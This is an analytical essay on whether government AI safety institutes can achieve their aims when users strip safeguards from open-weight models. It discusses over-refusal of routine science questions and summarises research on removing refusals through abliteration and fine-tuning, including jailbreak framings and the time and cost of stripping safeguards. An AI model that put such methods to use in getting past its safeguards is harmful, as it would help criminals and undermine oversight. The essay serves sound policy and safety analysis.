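# Can government AI safety institutes achieve their aims when users can modify released models?

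## What AI safety institutes are and how released models are protected

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and helps develop standards for them, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and an international network of such bodies now has ten members.

Critics doubt that the institutes' work achieves much. AI companies give their models safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Companies train some safeguards into the model and place others around it. Users can often remove or bypass them soon after release, so a government may have spent weeks testing a model that differs from the one people use. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the institutes do and partly on who holds the model.

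### Origins

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most capable general-purpose models. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit signed a declaration about "frontier" models, which they defined as general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They worried that people would deliberately misuse such models and that the models might not do what their makers intended. Their greatest concerns were cybersecurity and biotechnology.

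The US government announced its own institute that same month and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" because the process that led to Bletchley shaped them all.

Other governments copied the arrangement more loosely. Singapore gave the job to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, in May 2024. Canada's deputy prime minister promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, and it opened that November, as did South Korea's. Australia announced one a year later. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, differs in that it enforces the EU's AI Act, but it also has an AI safety unit that does much the same work as an institute.

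In November 2024 the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. By February 2026 the network had dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name and was publishing advice on how to run automated tests, as NIST reported in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST listed the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

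The institutes are small compared with the companies whose models they test. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has "over 100" technical staff.

### New names and the turn towards national security

Britain was the first to rename its institute, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on the gravest risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit serious crimes, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same.

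The American change came in June 2025 and went further. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, restructured the institute and its responsibilities and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift of attention towards the potential of commercial AI, while work on safety and vulnerabilities continued. The Department of Commerce gave the centre several tasks that plainly served national interests. It was to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour in rival countries' AI, and to work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It was also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

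The interest in security predates these renamings, though. The Bletchley signatories had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. In November 2024, while the American body was still the AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency. NIST announced it in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and has since added that the group grew under CAISI to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Testing for dangerous capabilities was part of the work from the start and continued after every change of name. The two governments cut back the broader sense of "safety", and Lutnick added competition with China and the promotion of domestic industry to the American body's aims.

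The American centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST gives no date or reason for the change on the centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it probably follows from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that it covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and keeps the existing legal definition of the technology. The White House said the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing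 capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

CAISI very probably became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026 to comply with the order. NIST last modified its general page on the field, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, one day after the order. NIST's list of the centre's news fits this timing. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, still has CAISI in its title, while more recent items, including a draft guide open for public comment until February 2027, have CAISSI. The centre's work does not seem to have changed with its name, since the tasks on the CAISSI page are close to those Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

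### What the institutes do

Evaluations are the core of an AI safety institute's work. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks to find out how it behaves and what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or give useful advice on growing a pathogen. Araujo and colleagues identify three functions organized around evaluations: research, standards and cooperation.

The research is mostly empirical. Staff develop better tests, study how to make models safer and pay outside scientists to do the same, because the field is young and has no settled way to measure most of what governments want to know. The institutes also work on standards, using the results to write guidance for companies, which takes the form of voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States and feeds into binding rules in the EU. They cooperate with AI companies, other parts of government and each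 other. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a model before its release, and in 2026 they were still publishing joint work.

The three functions overlap considerably in practice. For example, when CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it needed tests based on earlier research, and other governments could use its findings. None of the first-wave institutes has regulatory powers, so companies are mostly free to ignore findings they dislike.

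Araujo and colleagues also collect the complaints that analysts had made about the institutes by late 2024. Some thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected matters such as fairness or national competitiveness. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or were too close to the companies whose products they test. The complaint about safeguards is more technical, and understanding it requires some knowledge of what a model physically is.

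### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude consist mainly of weights, a list of many billions of numbers. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it.

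Training sets the values of the weights. The developer starts with random numbers and feeds in a huge amount of text. At each step, the software compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the simplest version of this update, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and *η* is a small number that controls the size of the change.

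Fine-tuning continues the training process from the finished weights, using a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that the model's drafts match the firm's style. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, because the model can already use language and has general knowledge, so the new examples only have to change its behavior.

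Developers use fine-tuning for safety too. They collect requests that the model should turn down, pair them with polite refusals, and train the model until it reliably responds that way. Often they add a stage in which human raters or another model score its answers. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same file of numbers as everything else the model has learned, so anyone else with the file can run the same procedure using examples that comply with those requests.

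### The layers of protection

Trained refusals are one of several layers of protection. Someone attempting petty fraud might ask a model to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and asks the customer to confirm a password.

Suppose first that the model is closed, meaning that people can reach it only through services its developer controls or licenses. The request travels to the company's computers under the user's account. A filter, often a smaller AI model, scores the message for signs of fraud and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it on many such requests. If it writes the fake message anyway, another filter can score the reply and block it. The company can also record the exchange and warn or ban a customer who keeps trying. Once its staff learn of a wording that works, they can tighten the filters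 or retrain the model, and every user gets the updated version whether they want it or not.

None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The user might say that the message is a sample for a course that teaches bank staff to recognise fraud. This would be a very mild jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model past its safeguards without changing the model. Serious jailbreaks can be long and strange, and people often use software to find them. Even the mild kind is difficult to stop, partly because the story about the course could be true. The refusals and filters depend only on the text, and an honest trainer and a fraudster can send the same words. Safeguards strict enough to stop the fraudster will therefore also turn away the trainer.

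Now suppose that the model is open-weight, like GLM-5.2, so anyone can download the weights. The same person copies the file and runs it on their own machine or on rented servers. They need no account to use the model, no company has a record of what they ask, and there are no filters unless they install some. Some developers publish filters for use with their weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and a business that builds a public product has good reason to run them. A fraudster will leave them out, which takes no skill.

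Refusals are the only protection that remains, because they are part of the file itself. The fraudster can try as many jailbreaks as they like with nobody watching. They can also modify the model, which means changing its weights, either by fine-tuning them on examples of compliance or by editing the numbers directly. Whoever makes a modified copy can post it online, and the next fraudster then only has to download it. The developer can later release a safer version but cannot recall the old one.

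| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the weights | Present; the user can only try to talk past them | Present at first; the user can train or edit them away |
| Filters on requests and replies | The company runs them | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Accounts, records and bans | The company controls them | None |
| Repairs after release | Reach every user | Reach only those who choose to update |

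The division is less clear in practice than in the table. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, because the largest ones need expensive hardware, and the host can add its own filters and user accounts. These protect against casual users, but a determined user can still get the weights elsewhere. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and the company trains the model on its own computers, so the customer can change the model's behavior without getting the weights. The company can still inspect the examples and shut the account. A closed model also stops being closed if someone steals or leaks its weights.

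## The institutes' aims and the argument that modification defeats them

According to their own documents, the institutes want to warn governments of what is coming, get developers to fix weaknesses, shape standards, and give the public some assurance about released models. The argument that modification defeats the institutes does not distinguish between these aims, although it is much stronger against public assurance than against warning governments.

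### Four aims

Informing government is the oldest aim. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" and expected its tests to work as an early warning system. The body, now the AI Security Institute, calls this aim "state awareness", which *Our Research Agenda* describes as sharing findings with policymakers and national security bodies, mainly in Britain and the United States, so that they can choose better policies. The American mandate is similar, but NIST also wants CAISI to assess who is adopting foreign systems and the state of international competition.

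The institutes need developers' cooperation to get weaknesses fixed. The British institute calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs", and its tests on criminal misuse are an example of this work. Staff wrote requests for technical help with crime, some openly harmful and some that could have an innocent purpose. They reworded these to make a much larger set, put them to several models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies would mean that the developer's refusal training had gaps, which the institute could then point out. The tests covered only text and single messages, so a model that did well might still help someone commit a crime over a longer conversation.

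On standards, the British institute turns its findings into recommended practices and tries to get developers and other governments to adopt them. CAISI does similar work through voluntary guidelines, and NIST also wants the United States to dominate international standards.

Public assurance is the hardest aim to define. The AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name, that outside tests support public confidence because the tester has no conflict of interest. It now describes a more indirect role, informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". In the United States, the Department of Commerce based its institute's 2024 strategy on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". None of the tasks NIST now lists for CAISI involves reassuring the public.

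The British institute has also refused from the start to certify anything. The 2023 founding paper ruled out designating any system as "safe". The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated this three months later, called itself a "secondary check" and disclaimed responsibility for companies' release decisions. In *Early lessons* it added that the science was "too nascent" for certification. It therefore offers the public only a fairly modest assurance that someone independent has looked at the company's claims. Some critics want much more. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, faulted the AI Safety Institute in *Safety first?* (2024) for failing to provide "appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe". The AI Safety Institute had taken care not to promise this, though a minister or a company could easily give the public the impression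 that it had.

### The argument in steps

The case against the institutes runs as follows:

1. Institutes try to reduce harm mainly by testing models and their safeguards around the time of release.
2. Users can soon remove those safeguards or get round them.
3. So the version that an institute tested is not the version that people misuse.
4. Institutes have no power over what happens after release.
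5. So institutes cannot achieve their aims.

Before any government AI safety institute existed, Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. The only way to be sure that people could not misuse an AI model would be to deny them direct use of it, which Howard thought would concentrate far too much power in a few companies. Howard was opposing a proposal to license the development of advanced models, and the alternative was to regulate how people use them.

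The Ada Lovelace Institute came closest to the third and fourth steps. It warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a safety institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. It was worried about companies, since small changes to a product can override safety features that the developer built in. Changes by users also mean that the model in use is not the one that was tested, even if every company acts in good faith. The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that safety institutes cannot block a release or attach conditions to it, and compared this with testing a new drug when the regulator has no say over whether the drug goes on sale.

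The first step is roughly accurate but omits the distinction between capability and safeguard evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, ideally with its safeguards off, while a safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get past them. The British institute does both. Removing a safeguard makes the safeguard results out of date but has little effect on the capability results.

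The British government acknowledged the second step in the founding paper, where it wrote that existing safeguards could not stop "determined actors" and gave this as a reason for testing them. The AI Security Institute concedes in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that most kinds of safeguard are "largely infeasible" for open-weight models. When the government renamed the institute, a minister promised Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

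The institutes have almost no power over models after release, and it is unclear whether the remedy the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed would help. A power to block a release works only before the release. For an open-weight model, that power would be valuable only if the regulator had jurisdiction over the developer and foresaw what users would do with the weights. Once the weights are public, a regulator with every power the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for could withdraw only the official download.

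### Where the last step fails

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if each aim also depends on safeguards that keep working in the version people use. This is true of only some of the aims.

An institute's findings can still inform government after users modify a model. Suppose an institute switches off a model's safeguards and finds that the model can break into a small company's network. If someone later downloads the model and trains away its refusals, the finding remains true and describes the modified copy better than the original. The government can use the finding to warn companies, pay for better defences or prepare the police, provided it hears in time.

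Modification can also hurt this aim by adding abilities. In *Early lessons*, the institute acknowledged that users can improve a model in "unforeseeable ways", for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to software tools. Testers imitate this work, but the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a motivated person could achieve. A government that relied on such a test might therefore underestimate the danger. This weakness is different from the one in the argument, which concerns safeguards that users remove.

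Modification only partly defeats the aim of fixing weaknesses. A repair to a closed model is useful until someone finds a way round it. Even a temporary repair helps, because it slows the next attacker and many attackers are not very persistent. With an open-weight model, a repair helps only if the developer makes it before release, and then only until someone removes it. An institute therefore achieves less by helping to fix an open-weight model, and how much less depends on how hard the repair is to remove.

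The argument succeeds against public assurance if that means promising that a released model is safe. Such a promise is a prediction about every copy and every user. For an open-weight model, it fails as soon as one person posts a copy without refusals, whatever tests found before the release. For a closed model, an institute could make a narrower claim, such as that skilled testers needed a certain number of hours to get past the safeguards on a certain date. That claim could be useful, but the institute would need to renew it regularly, and few members of the public would take it to mean that the model is safe.

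Whether modification defeats a standard depends on what the standard requires. Users can undo the effect of a rule that developers must train their models to refuse certain requests, but modification doesn't affect a rule that developers must test a model with its safeguards off before deciding whether to publish the weights.

### What a model cannot tell from a request

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection, one that would hold even if nobody could modify or jailbreak a model. They argue that whether an answer does harm usually depends on who asked for it, what that person does with it and what defences are in place. The model receives only the text, as in the case of the fraudster who claimed to be training bank staff. On this view, safety is a property of the whole situation in which people use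 a model, and tests of the model alone will miss most of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open the attached document. Thousands of office workers send emails like this every day. The harm is in the attachment, which the fraudster never has to show the model, so a model could rule out helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that the best defences are those email providers already run, such as scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

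They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise true news stories for someone who planned to present them misleadingly. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading material to be 50 times as influential on social media as outright falsehoods.

The costs on each side decide when refusal makes sense. Let *p* be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, *h* the extra harm that an answer allows one of them to do, and *b* the benefit of an answer to an honest user. If the model cannot tell the senders apart, refusing everyone does more good than harm only when

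*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If one sender in a thousand means harm, refusing is justified only if the extra harm from that sender, *h*, is more than 999 times the benefit to each honest sender. For an ordinary business email, it is far less. Fraudsters can write their own emails, so *h* is small, and a refusal would annoy everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, at least where the model only writes the message.

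Their case is weaker where a model carries out the whole fraud. For the 2023 Bletchley summit, the British institute worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to show an AI agent (a model that plans and acts by itself) attempting a phishing attack. Its only instruction was to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered. The agent drew up a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. The harmful purpose was clear from the instruction, so a well-trained model had good reason to refuse. A careful criminal could split the job into innocent-looking parts and give them to separate agents, but would then have to do the planning and join the parts together. People usually have to give a model more of the context if they want it to do more of the work.

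### A request about pathogens

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They write that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the harder parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions that come up along the way are ordinary biology questions, so a developer who wanted certainty that a model could not help a bioterrorist would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

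This is convincing for a question about why a cell culture keeps dying, but much less so for a request to make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. Few people have an honest reason to ask for that, and those who do mostly work in laboratories with colleagues and biosafety officers to consult. The possible harm is enormous, so even if only a tiny share of the senders mean harm, *p* × *h* could easily be the larger side, and the model can justify refusing without knowing who is asking.

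The claim that information is not the bottleneck is also weaker than it was. The British institute's early tests found that models and web searches often gave users much the same information, but that models could sometimes coach people and troubleshoot their problems, which a search engine does not do. Someone whose cell culture is dying needs help with troubleshooting. The institute added that models were often wrong and could set a novice back. But it also found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and models have improved a great deal since.

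Later tests suggest that developers can separate the obvious cases but struggle with disguised ones. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered almost every harmless biology question, and the lowest score was 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of blanket refusal has therefore not come true for most general models. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology company LatchBio reports that, on a different set of questions, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. The results most likely differ because LatchBio's testers wrote the dangerous questions to look innocent, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a real attacker to do.

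More capable models may get better at spotting such questions. The forum post *Can large language models identify novel threats part 1* gives the example of someone who asks which steel alloys can withstand prolonged spinning at high temperatures. A weaker model might answer, while a stronger one might connect the question with uranium enrichment equipment. But an engineer designing an ordinary industrial machine could ask the same thing. A better guess about what a question might lead to raises the model's estimate of *p* without revealing who is asking.

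Evžen Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to supply that missing fact from outside the model by letting only verified users receive sensitive answers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a related measure: a company that runs a closed model can review the hundreds of requests from one account, which show far more about a person's intentions than any single message. Both measures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety lies largely outside the model, but neither works on a copy that someone runs at home.

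### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had made important points but gone too far. O'Keefe argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thought finding the best place to intervene takes skill and that blanket statements excluding one or the other "are not helpful".

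The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and training models to refuse were not useless. They allowed exceptions to their argument for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject agreed. They accepted this in a correction that helps O'Keefe's case, adding that refusing to generate any nudity is still a "worthwhile tradeoff" because it burdens honest users less than refusing to write emails would.

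That concession means a lack of context does not by itself rule out a safeguard in the model if few people have a legitimate reason to ask or the possible harm is very large. Help with making pathogens more dangerous meets that test more clearly than nude images do. O'Keefe is therefore right about some of the risks that matter most to the institutes, while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing and probably about most everyday fraud.

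Developers can also limit what a model is able to do for anyone, so that it doesn't have to judge users' intentions. *Position* (2026) calls this capability control and separates it from alignment, which depends more on context and on what people prefer. One method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The resulting models did poorly on proxy tests for the ability to create biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. This is the best support for O'Keefe's position, though Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint still applies in a milder form, because honest biologists lose access to the same knowledge as terrorists.

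Although Narayanan and Kapoor are prominent critics of model-level safety, their essay recommends something very close to the first of the institutes' aims. They want red teams to stop testing whether anyone can misuse a model, because someone always can, and to find out what attackers could do with the best models available. As an example, they describe an AI system that gathers information from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals data and hides the traces. Society would need early warning of that ability to prepare its defences. They also want third parties to lead the work, because a developer that built the strongest possible hacking system from its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something dangerous, and so would rather not find out. A government institute has less reason to avoid such tests.

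Their criticism damages the case for public assurance more than the argument from modification does, because it applies even to an unmodified closed model with every safeguard working. An institute could test such a model perfectly and still know little about how much fraud people would commit with it, which depends on email scanners, banks and the police. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry paper, accounts for this by listing societal safeguards outside the model alongside the technical ones.

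O'Keefe's reply leaves a narrower role for testing safeguards where a refusal prevents serious harm with little burden on honest users. But a refusal prevents less harm when an attacker can get the answer elsewhere. SecureBio warns that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable open-weight models will answer the same questions. In the inequality, the availability of those answers lowers *h* and weakens the case for refusing. The case for safeguards inside the model therefore depends partly on how easily people can remove them from open-weight models.

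## Removing safeguards from models that anyone can download

The second step of the argument, that users can quickly remove a model's safeguards, is true of open-weight models. In recent tests, removing the trained refusals took between a few minutes and about ten hours and cost less than $500. Thousands of altered models are already online, so most people who want one don't have to make it. The evidence on how much these models help criminals is much weaker.

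### Why refusals come off cheaply

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that learned chemistry from its training text still has that chemistry in its weights after it learns to refuse questions about nerve agents. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a small amount of fine-tuning, or a single kind of edit to the weights, can remove the refusals. Whoever removes them does not have to teach the model anything about the dangerous subject.

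The editing method is called abliteration. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, and researchers found that these shift in a characteristic way when the model is about to refuse. Lin, Li and colleagues explain in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) that abliteration identifies this shift and stops the model from making it. It needs no further training, so it is usually cheaper than fine-tuning.

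Filters are even less of an obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which has four authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls them "trivial" to disable. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the job hard enough. The useful measure is therefore tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model.

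### How long it takes and what it costs

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 using a free program that automates abliteration. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the Financial Times article, reports that this took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. In tests that the Financial Times ran with Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

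Neither Google nor a person close to Meta disputed that abliteration removes refusals from the companies' open models. Google called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but the person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

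Alice had run a larger comparison a month earlier. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, describes using the same program to alter six models, then giving the original and altered versions 110 dangerous requests on subjects from biological weapons to phishing. The altered versions answered between 96% and 100% of them. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every request to answering every one. Strong safety training in the original did not seem to make a model harder to alter. The percentages measure how often the models answered, and Orr gives no figures for whether the answers were correct.

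Removing safeguards from the largest models takes more effort. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports a test on Kimi K2.5, which was among the strongest open-weight models when researchers evaluated it in April 2026. An expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of computing to cut its refusal rate on standard tests from 100% to 5%. Ten hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not an organised criminal group. The fine-tuned model gave detailed instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and the researchers found that it had kept nearly all of its abilities.

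### TamperBench

Demonstrations like these could have succeeded because the chosen model was unusually easy to tamper with. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

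They also required the altered model to remain competent. If *m* is the original model and *m*′ the altered one, they looked for the version with the highest harmfulness, *H*(*m*′), that met the condition

*U*(*m*′) ≥ 0.9 × *U*(*m*),

where *U* is the score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack that made the model agree to everything but cost it a fifth of its score would not count.

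All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks, and ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The attacks also worked on five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores too, so a business that adapts a model can accidentally weaken its refusals. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. One from the French company Mistral scored 0.64 before any modification.

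The competence condition matters because modification can reduce a model's ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition and pursued harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model still looked dangerous on the harmfulness scale, but it would have had little knowledge to offer someone planning an attack, however readily it complied. The objection that removing safeguards damages a model therefore holds for careless modification but not in general. With some searching, the researchers found settings that removed the refusals from every model and preserved at least nine-tenths of its score on the knowledge test.

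The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates by calling the tested models "leading", since the main experiments covered models with at most eight billion weights, far smaller than the best open ones. Hossain and colleagues tested only two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights. After fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples, these scored 0.86 and 0.93, both higher than their smaller relatives under the same kind of attack. Together with the Kimi result, this suggests that size offers little protection, though few researchers have published tests on the very largest models.

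Removing refusals can also change a model in ways that a knowledge test would miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and altered models from two families on a betting task that the originals never refused. The altered models bet on a rise more often (by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen) and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. None of the models showed real skill at the task, so this is evidence of altered judgement, not lost ability. It slightly supports the third step of the argument, because the altered copy differs from the model an institute tested in more than its refusals.

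### Willing models and useful answers

A specific and convincing answer gets a higher harmfulness score, even if it is wrong. Two studies from 2026 came closer to measuring what a criminal would gain.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot benchmark in July. It graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, gave to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak or follow-up. Around a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

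The other models were not very strict either. Across the whole sample, models refused outright only 57% of the time, and another 15% of answers opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers said they were doing research rather than planning harm, although the technical content of the request was the same. Removing the safeguards therefore makes a model more likely to help, but a would-be terrorist who is prepared to lie can often get help from an unmodified model. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, and two stripped models are too few to show how such models behave in general.

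The AI Security Institute's study of fraud is more informative about the quality of the help. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each test was a conversation of twelve fixed prompts that followed a fraud from planning to avoiding detection and finding more victims. In one version the user admitted criminal intent, and in the other they disguised the same requests, for example as research for a security presentation.

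This produced 20,088 evaluations, which another AI model graded on two scales from 1 to 6. "Actionability" measured whether a criminal could use the answer as it stood, and "information access" measured how far it went beyond what experts thought a web search would provide. A score of four meant ready-to-use material for actionability, and detailed guidance with troubleshooting for information access.

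Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had fine-tuned an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. These two models scored four or more for actionability on 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% across all the models. The gap was much smaller for information access, at 10.7% against 7.5%. Removing the safeguards probably made these models much more likely to write a scammer's messages, but there is little sign that they contained much more information about fraud than the others.

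The highest scores on disguised requests fit this reading. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 had the highest predicted score for actionability, 3.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, had the lowest, 1.45. But Mistral Medium, an ordinary closed model, had the highest predicted score for information access, 3.11, compared with 2.85 for the uncensored Llama. That Llama has only eight billion weights, and removing its refusals could not add knowledge it lacked.

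The objection that a compliant model may give poor help is largely right about fraud, at least for the models in this study. More than three-quarters of the uncensored models' answers did not provide ready-to-use material. Some of the high scores also look doubtful. One uncensored model, when asked for realistic backstories for fake dating profiles, advised the user to be "authentic and honest", and the automated grader still gave this a four for actionability. Mai and colleagues treat the advice as a remnant of safety training that no longer leads to refusals. They also acknowledge that some high scores may be grading errors, and that they did not compare the models with people using a search engine.

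The study cannot show whether modification reduced the models' ability, because the 14 models did not include the original version of either uncensored model. Without the originals, it also cannot show that the missing safeguards caused the whole difference in scores, since the uncensored models differed from most of the others in size and maker too.

The institute's public summary goes further than the paper. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* attributes the small share of high-scoring answers "almost entirely" to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's own figures make this very unlikely. It tested some models several times with different amounts of reasoning, which gives about 30 configurations, and only two of these were uncensored. If all of them faced the same prompts, the uncensored models' share of the answers that scored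 four or more for actionability was about

(2 ÷ 30) × (22.5 ÷ 5.6) ≈ 27%.

Even if the two ordinary open-weight models from Mistral did just as badly, closed models would still account for nearly half of the usable help. Uncensored models were several times more likely to give such help, but much of it came from other models.

The study's reassuring finding that text models gave fraudsters only limited help will also date quickly. The uncensored Llama derives from a model that Meta released in 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. The AI Security Institute later found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to a closed model released only five months earlier. A copy of such a model with its safeguards removed would be far more capable than the models in the fraud study.

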